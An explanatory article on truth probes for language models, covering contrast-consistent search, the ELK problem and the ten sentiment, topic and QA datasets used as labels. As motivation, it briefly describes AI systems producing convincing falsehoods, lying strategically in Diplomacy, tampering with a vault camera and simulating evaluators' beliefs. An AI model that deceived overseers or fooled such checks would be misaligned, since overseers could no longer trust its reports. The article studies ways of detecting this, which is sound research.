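# Sentiment, topic and question-answering datasets as truth labels for probing latent knowledge

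## What is a truth probe, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A truth probe is a small classifier that guesses whether a statement is true from the values a language model computes while processing it. The probe does not change the model. AI safety researchers are interested in truth probes because a model's answers may not match the information it holds internally, and because nobody can check the answers to hard enough questions from outside. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) claimed to have found such a probe without using true-or-false labels, and tested the claim on ten ordinary language-processing datasets.

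### Activations and linear probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in advance, so anything they encode was learned during training. A probe usually needs only one list per text, and Burns and colleagues mostly used the one for the last token in the last layer.

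The simplest kind of probe is linear. It has one weight for each number in the list, plus one extra number called the bias. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds the bias. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1, so that people can read it as a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

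Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the text x, θ is the weight vector and b is the bias.

Suppose a toy model has three activations per text, where a real one has a thousand or more. The text "Are cats mammals? Yes" produces the activations (2, −1, 0.5), and the same question followed by "No" produces (−1, 1, 0.5). The probe has weights (1, 0.5, −1) and a bias of 0.2. For the "Yes" text, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is about 0.77. For the "No" text, the total is −1 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.8, and the sigmoid is about 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the first text as true and the second as false.

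The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie. This is why researchers talk about looking for a "truth direction". Flipping the sign of every weight and of the bias reverses the direction, so 0.77 becomes 0.23 and 0.31 becomes 0.69. The probe still separates the two texts, but it now scores them the wrong way round.

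The same formula could be used for a probe that detects whether a text is in French or whether its author is angry. A probe is called a "truth probe" because of how someone chose its weights and how someone reads its output. The name also assumes that the model's activations can separate true from false statements, which is possible only if the model is able to evaluate the statement and actually does so while processing the text. Burns and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their method and add that it is unclear exactly when it holds.

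### Why look inside a model at all?

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes some variation on asking the model as the most common way in practice to find out what it knows. But the usual training methods do not reward truth as such.

A language model is first trained to predict text that people wrote. Where people commonly get something wrong, the wrong statement is often the better prediction, so a model that predicts well will reproduce it. Developers then often train the model further on human ratings of its answers. This helps with errors the raters can spot, but when they can't spot an error, they reward whatever looks right, which pushes the model towards convincing falsehoods. Burns and colleagues make both points, and add that a chatbot trained to keep users engaged may learn to produce text that is compelling but false. They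 attribute the problem to the training objective rather than the model's ability, and conclude that bigger models alone probably won't fix it.

Burns and colleagues also motivate their work with an example of strategic lying. In the board game Diplomacy, players gain by lying to one another. An AI system that learns the game by reinforcement learning (training by reward) might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect, but still represent internally whether a given message is a lie. Asking such a system for the truth would be close to useless, while a probe on its activations might still work. They ran no tests on models that actively lie or deceive, because they knew of no existing set-up for doing so.

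The hope behind truth probes is that training leaves something truth-like inside the model, even when training distorts the model's output. Keeping track of what is true helps with many tasks, so a model may learn to represent it. Information that a model holds, whether or not its output reports it, is called latent knowledge.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information that the model's weights encode. This usage makes it possible to distinguish dishonesty from ignorance. A model is dishonest, in this sense, when its output contradicts something it encodes. If it answers wrongly because it never learned the fact, it is ignorant, and no probe will find the right answer in its activations.

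### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its name, usually shortened to ELK. Its running example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan of action, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that the footage shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the camera is no longer reliable, and ELK is the problem of training it to report this. The natural first attempt is to attach a question-answering part, the "reporter", and train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two different reporters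 would pass that training. The direct translator converts what the system has worked out into human terms and reports what is true. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two give identical answers wherever people label the situation correctly, so training does not favour the honest one. Their answers differ only when the footage has fooled people, which is when the reporter is needed.

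The problem gets worse if a few of the training labels contain the kinds of mistakes people tend to make. The human simulator then fits the labels better than the direct translator does, so training will select the simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They point out that "latent" has to mean hidden from whoever is asking. Their simplest example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have only the same reports, so they can check an answer about rainfall but not one about whether the sun was shining. They therefore cannot directly reward a correct answer about the sun. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that gives feedback on behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training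 is correct. This is because, as in the vault example, a system that simulates its evaluators behaves just like an honest one as long as the evaluators are right.

This is a reason to look inside the model, where activations might differ even if behaviour does not. The theorem does not rule out this approach, but it does not guarantee that it will work. Burns and colleagues present their work as a step in this direction. ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal on the basis of a single plausible counterexample, but Burns and colleagues treat the problem as an empirical one that experiments with existing models can help solve.

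### Probes with labels and probes without

To train a supervised truth probe, researchers collect statements labeled true or false. They run the statements through the model, record the activations, and adjust the probe's weights and bias until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. With a linear probe and a sigmoid, this is logistic regression. They then test the probe's accuracy on statements that weren't used in training.

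This approach has the same weakness that ARC found in its reporter, which also had access to the computation inside the model. A linear probe is far too small to simulate a human being, but it may not have to, because a language model has learned to predict human writing and its activations may already contain something like "what a person would say here". If all the labels are correct, they fit that feature as well as they fit the truth, so logistic regression could learn either one or a blend of the two.

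An unsupervised truth probe is trained without labels, so it needs a way to select a direction that doesn't rely on human judgements. Burns and colleagues used logical consistency, in a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS). If the probe gives a high probability to a statement, it should give a low one to the statement's negation. They argued that truth has this property and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it. If that were right, the method might work on questions where human labels are wrong or do not exist, which made it exciting as an approach to ELK.

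Testing a CCS probe still requires labels, because its accuracy can only be measured on questions with known answers. The training objective does not determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways in their evaluations and kept the higher accuracy.

### Why both kinds need answers that people already know

A supervised probe needs labels for training, and an unsupervised probe needs them just as much for evaluation. Unsupervised training always returns some direction, and the only evidence that this direction relates to truth, rather than to sentence length or politeness, comes from comparing the probe's output with known answers.

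Those answers are an imperfect standard for judging a probe. Researchers would like to compare the probe with what the model knows, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for this, as opposed to what people think they know. A dataset's reference answers are facts about the world or about a text, as human beings judged them. Scoring a probe against them measures the model's knowledge only if the model knows the answers too.

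Suppose an unsupervised probe agrees with the reference answers 70% of the time. It could have missed the other 30% because it found a poor direction or because the model lacked the knowledge. To help separate these explanations, Burns and colleagues trained a supervised probe on the same activations and treated its accuracy as a ceiling. If logistic regression trained on the labels reaches 85% on those questions, then a linear probe can recover at least that much from the activations, and the unsupervised probe falls 15 points short. This comparison makes the errors easier to interpret, but it is much less informative about the correct answers, since both probes might be getting them right by using a feature that merely correlates with truth on that dataset.

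The test data therefore has to consist of questions that people can answer confidently and that the model can probably answer too, even though the method is meant for questions people cannot check. A team at EleutherAI that worked on a successor to CCS remarked that earlier results came only from standard question-answering benchmarks. Those benchmarks were not designed to test what happens when the model is untruthful or when the questions are too hard for the labellers. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a later method that elicits skills from a model without supervision and is not a probe. They also judge their method by comparing it with training on human labels, on tasks that cover common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and the helpfulness of answers.

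Questions with agreed answers are easy to find because language-processing researchers have been producing datasets of them for years. Burns and colleagues used ten of these datasets, including one of IMDB film reviews, each labelled as favourable or unfavourable. Their example is the review "I loved this movie." They write a question asking whether its sentiment is positive or negative, then make two copies, one ending in the answer "positive" and the other in "negative". Since the review is favourable, the copy ending in "positive" counts as true and the other as false.

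That is fair in a sense, since it is true that the sentiment of "I loved this movie." is positive. But a probe could score perfectly on such pairs by detecting only whether the last word suits the review's tone, which is far from knowing whether a diamond is gone when a camera still shows it. A probe that tracks truth would get the same score on film reviews, so a high score there doesn't show which kind of probe we have.

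## Why were sentiment, topic and question-answering datasets used as truth data?

Burns and colleagues could use these ten datasets as truth data because each comes with correct answers, and a question with one right and one wrong answer can be turned into a true statement and a false one. Researchers had built the datasets to measure how well software handles ordinary language tasks, such as sorting news by topic or choosing the sensible ending to a story. Most of the data, including the film reviews, isn't obviously about truth.

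### The ten datasets

The table groups the datasets by task. In an entailment task, the question is whether one text follows from another.

| Family | Dataset | Original task | Who or what supplied the label | What "true" means after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDB | Tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones | The reviewer's star rating | The answer matches the rating |
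| Sentiment | Amazon | Do the same for product reviews | The customer's star rating | The answer matches the rating |
| Topic | AG News | Sort news items into four topics | The item's news category | The answer picks out that category |
| Topic | DBpedia-14 | Sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes | The entry's class in DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia | The answer picks out that class |
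| Entailment | RTE | Decide whether a text implies a hypothesis | Human annotators | The answer is right about whether the hypothesis follows |
| Entailment | QNLI | Decide whether a text contains the answer to a question | Annotators' questions and answers on Wikipedia passages | The answer is right about whether the text is enough |
| Story completion | COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | Human judgement of plausibility | The answer is the more plausible sentence |
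| Story completion | Story Cloze | Choose the ending of a four-sentence story | People who wrote a fitting and an unfitting ending | The answer is the fitting ending |
| Questions on a passage | BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question with a passage at hand | Annotators who read the passage | The answer agrees with the passage |
| Physical common sense | PIQA | Choose the method that achieves a practical goal | People who wrote a working and a faulty method | The answer is the method that works |

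### From a class label to a truth label

A class label is neither true nor false by itself. "Positive" becomes right or wrong only as an answer to a question about a particular review. If q is the question (including the text it asks about), a is the answer at the end and y(q) is the dataset's label, then the truth label t is:

$$t(q, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = y(q) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

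A contrast pair contains the same question twice, once with each of two possible answers. One answer always matches the dataset's label, so every pair contains exactly one true statement and one false one.

Eight of the ten datasets have two possible answers per question. The sentiment datasets have "positive" and "negative"; RTE, QNLI and BoolQ have "yes" and "no"; and COPA, Story Cloze and PIQA have two candidate sentences. The topic datasets have more than two classes, so Burns and colleagues paired the correct topic for each text with a randomly chosen wrong one and put the two in random order.

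Drawing the wrong topic at random makes the topic questions easier than the original task. In AG News, each wrong topic has a one-in-three chance of being drawn. In DBpedia-14 the chance is one in thirteen, so for an entry about a plant, the wrong option is usually something like "Album" or "Company" and only occasionally "Animal". A model can answer most of these questions by identifying the subject of the text very roughly.

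Each question also needs a wording, and most of the wordings came from a collection called the Public Pool of Prompts. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) used this collection to train a language model called T0. Each prompt is a template with gaps for the text and the possible answers. Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions wrote the templates, and their main instruction was to make them understandable to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. When the paper was published, the pool held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets.

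Burns and colleagues report using 8 to 13 prompts per dataset, although their appendix lists only 5 for QNLI. The appendix lists 96 prompts in total, about 70 of them from the pool. Burns and colleagues wrote all eight DBpedia prompts and added one to three of their own to each of five other datasets. Using several wordings per question let them check how much a method's accuracy depended on phrasing.

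They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset, except COPA, which has only 500. They balanced the labels, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores no better than chance. They used 60% of the examples for training and 40% for testing, which leaves 400 test questions per dataset, or 200 for COPA, and 3,800 in total. They say they didn't use more data because of the computation required, since every question has to go through every model once for each combination of prompt and answer.

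### Three contrast pairs written out

Here is an invented film review in one of the IMDB prompts that Burns and colleagues wrote:

> Consider the following example: "The plot made no sense and I left before the end." Between negative and positive, the sentiment of this example is negative

> Consider the following example: "The plot made no sense and I left before the end." Between negative and positive, the sentiment of this example is positive

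The review is unfavourable, so the copy ending in "negative" is true. It would be false if we replaced the review with a favourable one and changed nothing else.

The AG News version looks slightly different. Suppose the item is about an airline, the correct topic is "Business", the random draw produced "Sports" as the wrong topic, and "Sports" happened to come first:

> Consider the following example: "Shares in the airline fell 6% after it cut its profit forecast." Choice 1: Sports. Choice 2: Business. Between choice 1 and choice 2, the topic of this example is choice 1

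> Consider the following example: "Shares in the airline fell 6% after it cut its profit forecast." Choice 1: Sports. Choice 2: Business. Between choice 1 and choice 2, the topic of this example is choice 2

The second copy is true. Its last words carry no information about business, so a model has to look up "choice 2" in the list of choices before it can compare the answer with the article. In the film example, the last word names the sentiment directly, so a model can make a cruder comparison between that word and the tone of the review.

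For BoolQ, Burns and colleagues took all ten of their prompts from the pool. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used the same dataset with a single prompt. With an invented passage and question, their wording gives this pair:

> Passage: The Danube rises in the Black Forest in Germany and flows into the Black Sea. After reading this passage, I have a question: does the Danube flow into the Mediterranean? True or False? Answer: True.

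> Passage: The Danube rises in the Black Forest in Germany and flows into the Black Sea. After reading this passage, I have a question: does the Danube flow into the Mediterranean? True or False? Answer: False.

The correct answer is "False", so the copy ending in "False" is the true one. This is confusing to read but doesn't harm the method, because the truth label depends on whether the answer is correct, not on which word expresses it. A reader could get this question right either by using the passage or by already knowing about the Danube.

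### Reasons the paper gives

Burns and colleagues set out to answer yes-no questions with well-defined answers, but they add in a footnote that, strictly speaking, any two mutually exclusive answers will do, such as "positive" and "negative" in sentiment classification. Datasets like these therefore qualify, though they don't explain why they picked these ten over others.

If a question is clear, either "yes" or "no" must be correct, because each is the negation of the other. "Positive" and "negative" exclude each other, but both might be wrong for a lukewarm review. Converting the datasets' labels into truth labels therefore relies on each dataset either leaving out such cases or assigning them one of the two labels.

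They also wanted to cover truthfulness in general, including reasoning and entailment. They contrast this broader notion with research on factuality. On this view, both "22 + 59 = 237" and "this paragraph implies that hypothesis" belong in the test, because a model can get either one right or wrong. Using varied datasets also let them check whether a probe had learned something peculiar to its training dataset, such as which of two answer words tends to be correct. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine, some of which use completely different answers.

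The researchers said they knew of no existing set-up for testing lies, which explains a gap in the evidence and may also explain why they used ordinary tasks instead. However, they mention this as a limitation, not as a reason for choosing film reviews.

### Reasons that can be inferred

Burns and colleagues do not state their other motives in the paper, but these are fairly easy to infer from how they ran the experiments. The most basic is that the datasets had known answers, which any test of a probe requires.

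It also helps if the models can do the tasks, but their ability varied a lot. In tests by Sanh and colleagues, T0 reached a median accuracy across prompts of 81% on RTE, 91% on COPA and 95% on Story Cloze, without training on any of the three. The version of Google's T5 that T0 was built from scored between 49% and 55% on them, about the same as guessing. So a question that is easy for people was not always easy for a 2021 language model, at least judging by its output. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a later rerun of the experiments, dealt with this by training a single shared probe only on the datasets that each model could solve.

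Convenience probably mattered as well. Other people had already written about 70 of the 96 prompts, so Burns and colleagues had less work to do and less opportunity to tune the wording in favour of their own method.

The probe and the model's own zero-shot answers, given without worked examples, could be compared easily because both used the same prompts. To get a zero-shot answer, Burns and colleagues checked which of the two candidate answers the model assigned the higher probability after the question. To get the probe's answer, they appended each candidate to the same question and read the activations. Since the questions were identical, any difference in accuracy came from how they extracted the answer. A new dataset about deception would have needed new prompts, and readers would have had no earlier zero-shot results for comparison.

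These are good reasons for a first experiment, but they give no reason to think that the datasets can distinguish truth from other things that make an answer correct. Burns and colleagues don't claim that they chose the datasets for that purpose.

### What kind of truth does each label record?

The conversion gives every dataset the same two truth values, but the facts behind them differ a lot.

A sentiment label records how many stars a reviewer gave. The text usually matches the rating, but someone might give a film two stars and then write three paragraphs praising the photography. A model that correctly read that text as favourable would be wrong according to the label.

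A topic label records a choice about how to classify an entry. Burns and colleagues describe the classes in DBpedia-14 as non-overlapping, which is true in that each entry has only one class. But an actor who became a senator is, in the ordinary sense, both an "Artist" and an "Office Holder". If the random draw paired those two classes, the conversion would count one of two reasonable answers as false.

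Entailment labels are easier to misread, because the question contains a second statement that can itself be true or false. Sanh and colleagues found that about 5% of the hypotheses in RTE also appeared in the web text used to pretrain their model, and that these were mostly short facts like "Paris is the capital of France". If such a hypothesis comes with a paragraph about cheese exports, the hypothesis is true but the paragraph doesn't imply it, so the correct answer is "no" and the copy of the question ending in "yes" counts as false. A probe that responded to the truth of the hypothesis would get this pair wrong.

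The labels in the story datasets fit the ordinary meaning of "true" least well. The characters in Story Cloze are invented, and neither of the two endings happened. One ending is correct because people find it the more natural continuation. In COPA, the correct answer is likewise the more plausible of two causes or effects, even though the less plausible one could sometimes happen.

Plausibility also plays a part in datasets other than those two. Sanh and colleagues sorted their data into tasks so they could test T0 on tasks it hadn't trained on, and they found the boundaries between tasks blurry. They noted that most entailment datasets don't clearly separate strict deduction from the looser conclusions people draw in everyday reading, and that in practice these datasets require common sense. Concerned that entailment overlapped with sentence completion, they kept both out of T0's main training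 data.

The answers in BoolQ and PIQA are the closest to what most people mean by facts. In BoolQ the passage normally contains the relevant fact, while PIQA relies on facts outside the prompt about how physical objects behave, such as whether a method for unblocking a sink works.

In seven of the ten datasets (sentiment, topic, entailment and BoolQ), the prompt contains the text that settles the answer. A model still needs to understand English to use that text, but it needs few stored facts about the world. Only COPA, Story Cloze and PIQA depend mainly on knowledge the model already has. If knowledge means what the weights encode, as it does for Farquhar and colleagues, much of this data tests reading comprehension rather than knowledge.

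A reasonable argument for combining these datasets is that if a model has one general feature for "this answer is correct", the feature should appear in both sentiment and question-answering tasks, and a probe that works on both is less likely to depend on the quirks of either dataset. However, in most of these datasets the correct answer is also the one that best fits the preceding text, so the probe may be detecting fit instead of correctness.

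### Some models had already trained on the answers

The datasets were so standard that model developers had used them too. Burns and colleagues report that T0 was trained on nine of the ten, all except RTE, and that its training data included some examples from their test sets. They therefore left T0 out of their averages.

That count looks too high. According to the dataset list in the paper by Sanh and colleagues, the main version of T0 was trained on four of the ten datasets: IMDB, Amazon, AG News and DBpedia-14. T0+ added PIQA, and T0++ also added BoolQ and COPA, which makes seven. RTE and Story Cloze appear only as evaluation data, and QNLI isn't on the list. Hugging Face's model card lists the same additions and states that the T0++ training data left out the entailment sets. Excluding T0 from the averages was still right, since even the main version was trained on the correct answers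 for all the sentiment and topic data.

Another of the six models, UnifiedQA, had been trained on BoolQ but on none of the other nine datasets. Burns and colleagues kept it in the averages because they didn't expect this overlap to make an important difference. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on a separate entailment dataset so that these models could give zero-shot answers. This step didn't use RTE or QNLI, but it did train both models on the entailment task.

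Training like this affects what we can conclude from a successful probe. A model rewarded for answering "negative" to hostile reviews is likely to represent "negative" as the answer it is about to give. A probe may score well by detecting that representation, but it would be detecting a trained response, and the aim was to find knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's output.

### How the data spread to later work

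People who wanted to check or improve CCS usually needed results comparable to the original ones, which gave them a reason to keep the same datasets. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reproduced the experiments on each dataset before training its shared probe. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang describe part of their work as adding baselines to the original CCS experiments. These baselines were "early exit" answers, which come from a model's intermediate layers instead of its final one.

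*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for training such probes. The package includes CCS, supervised probes for comparison, and a newer unsupervised method called VINC. VINC looks for a direction along which activations vary a lot, the two halves of a contrast pair get opposite scores, and paraphrases get similar ones. The instructions for new users start with two commands, which are only demonstrations. The first runs the package on IMDB, and the second compares several models on IMDB and Amazon. For its published results on VINC's successor, the EleutherAI team instead used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors in certain contexts.

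The largest reuse is by Liu and colleagues, who gathered 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They included nine of the original ten, replaced the Amazon data with Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, and took the DBpedia prompt directly from Burns and colleagues. Liu and colleagues were studying hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. They made incorrect examples for the classification datasets by swapping in a wrong label, so a hostile film review marked "Positive" counts as factually incorrect in their data, just like a wrong answer to a trivia question.

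Liu and colleagues pooled the data because they suspected that earlier probes had learned the peculiarities of single datasets. A probe they trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on held-out questions from that dataset but only 54% accurate on average across eight others. Training on many kinds of task raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task the probe had not seen, including short factual questions and summaries. This is a better result than high accuracy on film reviews alone, and they take it as support for a truth direction shared across tasks. The result doesn't show how much the sentiment and topic labels contributed, because those datasets were only a small part of the training mixture.

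More recent work still borrows labels, but often from data closer to plain fact. *DePass* (2025) trains its truth probe on TruthfulQA and on CounterFact, a dataset of factual sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect ending, that researchers had made for editing what a model has learned. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead trains one of its probes on statements written to be true or false, about cities and Spanish-to-English translations.

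## How does contrast-consistent search learn from these datasets, and how well did it do?

CCS doesn't need labels because every contrast pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, so a probe that tracks truth should give the two halves opposite scores. In the 2022 tests, CCS probes answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels.

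### Removing the trace of the last word

Burns and colleagues write x⁺ for the copy of a question that ends in the first possible answer and x⁻ for the copy that ends in the second. The plus sign doesn't mean that the answer is true or positive. In the IMDB prompts they wrote themselves, for example, x⁺ is the copy that ends in "negative".

The language model reads the two copies separately, and the researchers record its activations at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). Three of their models (T5, UnifiedQA and T0) have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The researchers tried activations from both parts and used whichever generally gave the lower training loss, which they could measure without labels. This was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. When they used the encoder, they had to include the proposed answer in its input, because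 otherwise it would have read the same text twice.

The most obvious difference between the two copies is the last word. If a probe gave 1 to every text ending in "positive" and 0 to every text ending in "negative", its scores for each pair would be perfectly opposite, but it would call every review favourable. To prevent this, CCS subtracts from each activation the average for its group:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

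Here μ⁺ is the average over all the x⁺ texts and μ⁻ is the average over all the x⁻ texts. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, a step they describe as less important, and did all of this separately for each prompt wording.

A toy example shows why the subtraction works. Suppose a single activation goes up by 3 if the text ends in "positive" and by 1 if the statement is true, and the dataset has one favourable and one unfavourable review.

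| Review | Last word | True? | Raw activation | Group average | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | positive | Yes | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Favourable | negative | No | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hostile | positive | No | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Hostile | negative | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

In the raw numbers, the last word has three times the effect of truth. The subtraction removes the word's effect and leaves both true statements at +0.5.

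This depends on the dataset containing both kinds of review. If both reviews were favourable, every text ending in "positive" would have an activation of 4 and every text ending in "negative" would have 0. Subtracting the averages would then leave only zeros, removing the truth signal along with the effect of the final word. So the balanced labels in these datasets help both the method and the scoring.

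The subtraction also removes only what every text in a group shares. Any feature that varies from pair to pair remains, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent one may not be knowledge.

### Two penalties instead of labels

The probe is the linear one described earlier, a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. It turns the two lists of activations into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, which are supposed to be the chances that x⁺ and x⁻ are true. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a quantity called the loss. For each pair, the loss has two parts:

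$$L_{\text{consistency}} = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

CCS adds the consistency loss to the confidence loss and averages the sum over all pairs. The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities of the two answers in a pair add up to one. The confidence loss is zero when the probe gives at least one of the answers a probability of zero.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to one half of a pair and 0.2 to the other. The probabilities sum to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller one is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Here are some other cases:

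| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Burns and colleagues combine a consistency loss with a confidence loss because a probe can trivially minimize either one alone. It can reach zero consistency loss by always outputting 0.5, or zero confidence loss by always outputting 0.

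With both parts in place, ignoring the text no longer gives a loss of zero, but it is still useful to know how low such a probe could get. If it outputs the same probability p for everything, its loss is:

$$L(p) = (2p - 1)^2 + p^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1$$

If a probe gives every statement the same probability p, its loss is 5p² − 4p + 1. The slope of this curve is 10p − 4, so the loss is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. The minimum is below 0.5 because lowering both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the confidence loss by more than it increases the consistency loss. A probe with a loss above 0.20 therefore satisfies the two conditions worse than a probe that has learned nothing. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* used this value as a baseline and found that the loss on test questions was sometimes above it.

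Training the probe takes little compute, since the language model has already done the most demanding computation. A typical dataset has 600 training questions, each in about nine wordings, which makes roughly 5,400 contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues trained on these pairs for 1,000 passes from each of ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss. Much less data was often enough, and in some cases a single pair gave good results, though this varied a lot between datasets. They took the success with so little data as a sign that the direction is easy to find.

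The paper presents consistency as the property of truth that makes the method possible, but later experiments suggest that the confidence loss matters more. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) slightly modified the confidence loss and trained probes on the language model Llama-2-7b with each part of the loss removed in turn. The full method reached 93% accuracy on Amazon reviews and 87% on IMDB. Accuracy was 94% and 81% without the consistency loss, and 67% and 60% without the confidence loss.

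Schouten and Bloem tested whether accuracy was low because the probes output 0.5 for everything. They changed the training to block the ways a probe could do that, and accuracy stayed low, at 64% and 58%. They argue that the confidence loss also pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a probe can only be confident if its weighted sums are far from zero. In a direction where the activations barely vary, a probe can be almost perfectly consistent just because both probabilities are close to 0.5 whatever the text says. On this account, CCS succeeds on film reviews largely because something related to the correct answer varies a lot in their activations. That is a weaker reason for optimism than the one in the original paper, and Farquhar and colleagues have also proved that features other than truth can satisfy the loss.

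### From two probabilities to one answer

After training, the probe has two estimates of the chance that the first answer is right: p⁺, and one minus p⁻. They may disagree, so CCS averages them:

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right)$$

For 0.9 and 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Since this is above 0.5, the probe chooses the first answer.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The sigmoid never changes the order of two numbers, and the bias is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. This leaves:

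$$\theta \cdot \left(\tilde{\phi}(x^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x^-)\right) > 0$$

The answer depends only on the difference between the two halves of the pair, so the probe needs to tell which of two statements is more likely to be true, but not whether a single statement is true. A probe can therefore have a high loss and still be accurate. If it gives 0.9 to the right answer and 0.6 to the wrong one, the loss is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, about three times that of the best constant guess, but the probe still picks the right answer.

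For similar reasons, Fry and colleagues recommend not treating the outputs as probabilities at all. They trained CCS on the BoolQ questions using activations from UnifiedQA, first from its encoder and then from its decoder. The encoder probe looked much more confident, but it was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. (UnifiedQA had been trained on BoolQ, so the second number says little about how well the method would do on unfamiliar questions.)

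The last step is to choose the sign, which determines which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues used the test labels for this, but they also describe a way to do it without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" on one side and "Paris is in Spain" on the other. If the probe tracks truth, one of these statements must be false, so the combined statement "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false too. The side where the probe puts the combined statement is therefore the false side. This method requires the model to evaluate combined statements, and Burns and colleagues did not try it. Bashkansky and colleagues later used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

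### The PCA probe

If the answer depends only on the difference between the halves, it is natural to look at the differences directly. Burns and colleagues did this with a simpler method that uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the direction along which data are most spread out. The PCA probe starts from the same pairs and the same centred activations. It takes the difference within each pair, then finds the direction v, of length one, along which these differences vary the most:

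$$d_i = \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-), \qquad v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

The probe answers a question based on whether v · d is positive or negative. It has no bias term and no random starting point, but someone still has to choose which sign means which answer.

This should work because subtracting one half of a pair from the other cancels anything they have in common, such as the plot of the film. The centring has already removed the average effect of the last word. In the toy example, subtracting the "negative" copy from the "positive" one leaves only +1 for the favourable review and −1 for the hostile one.

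The method never mentions probability or logic, but it makes similar demands on the activations. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the positions of the two halves along the direction v. Then the quantity that PCA maximises is:

$$\text{mean}\left[(s^+ - s^-)^2\right] = \text{mean}\left[(s^+)^2\right] + \text{mean}\left[(s^-)^2\right] - 2\,\text{mean}\left[s^+ s^-\right]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Emmons (2023) sets out this decomposition in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* and credits Nora Belrose with it.

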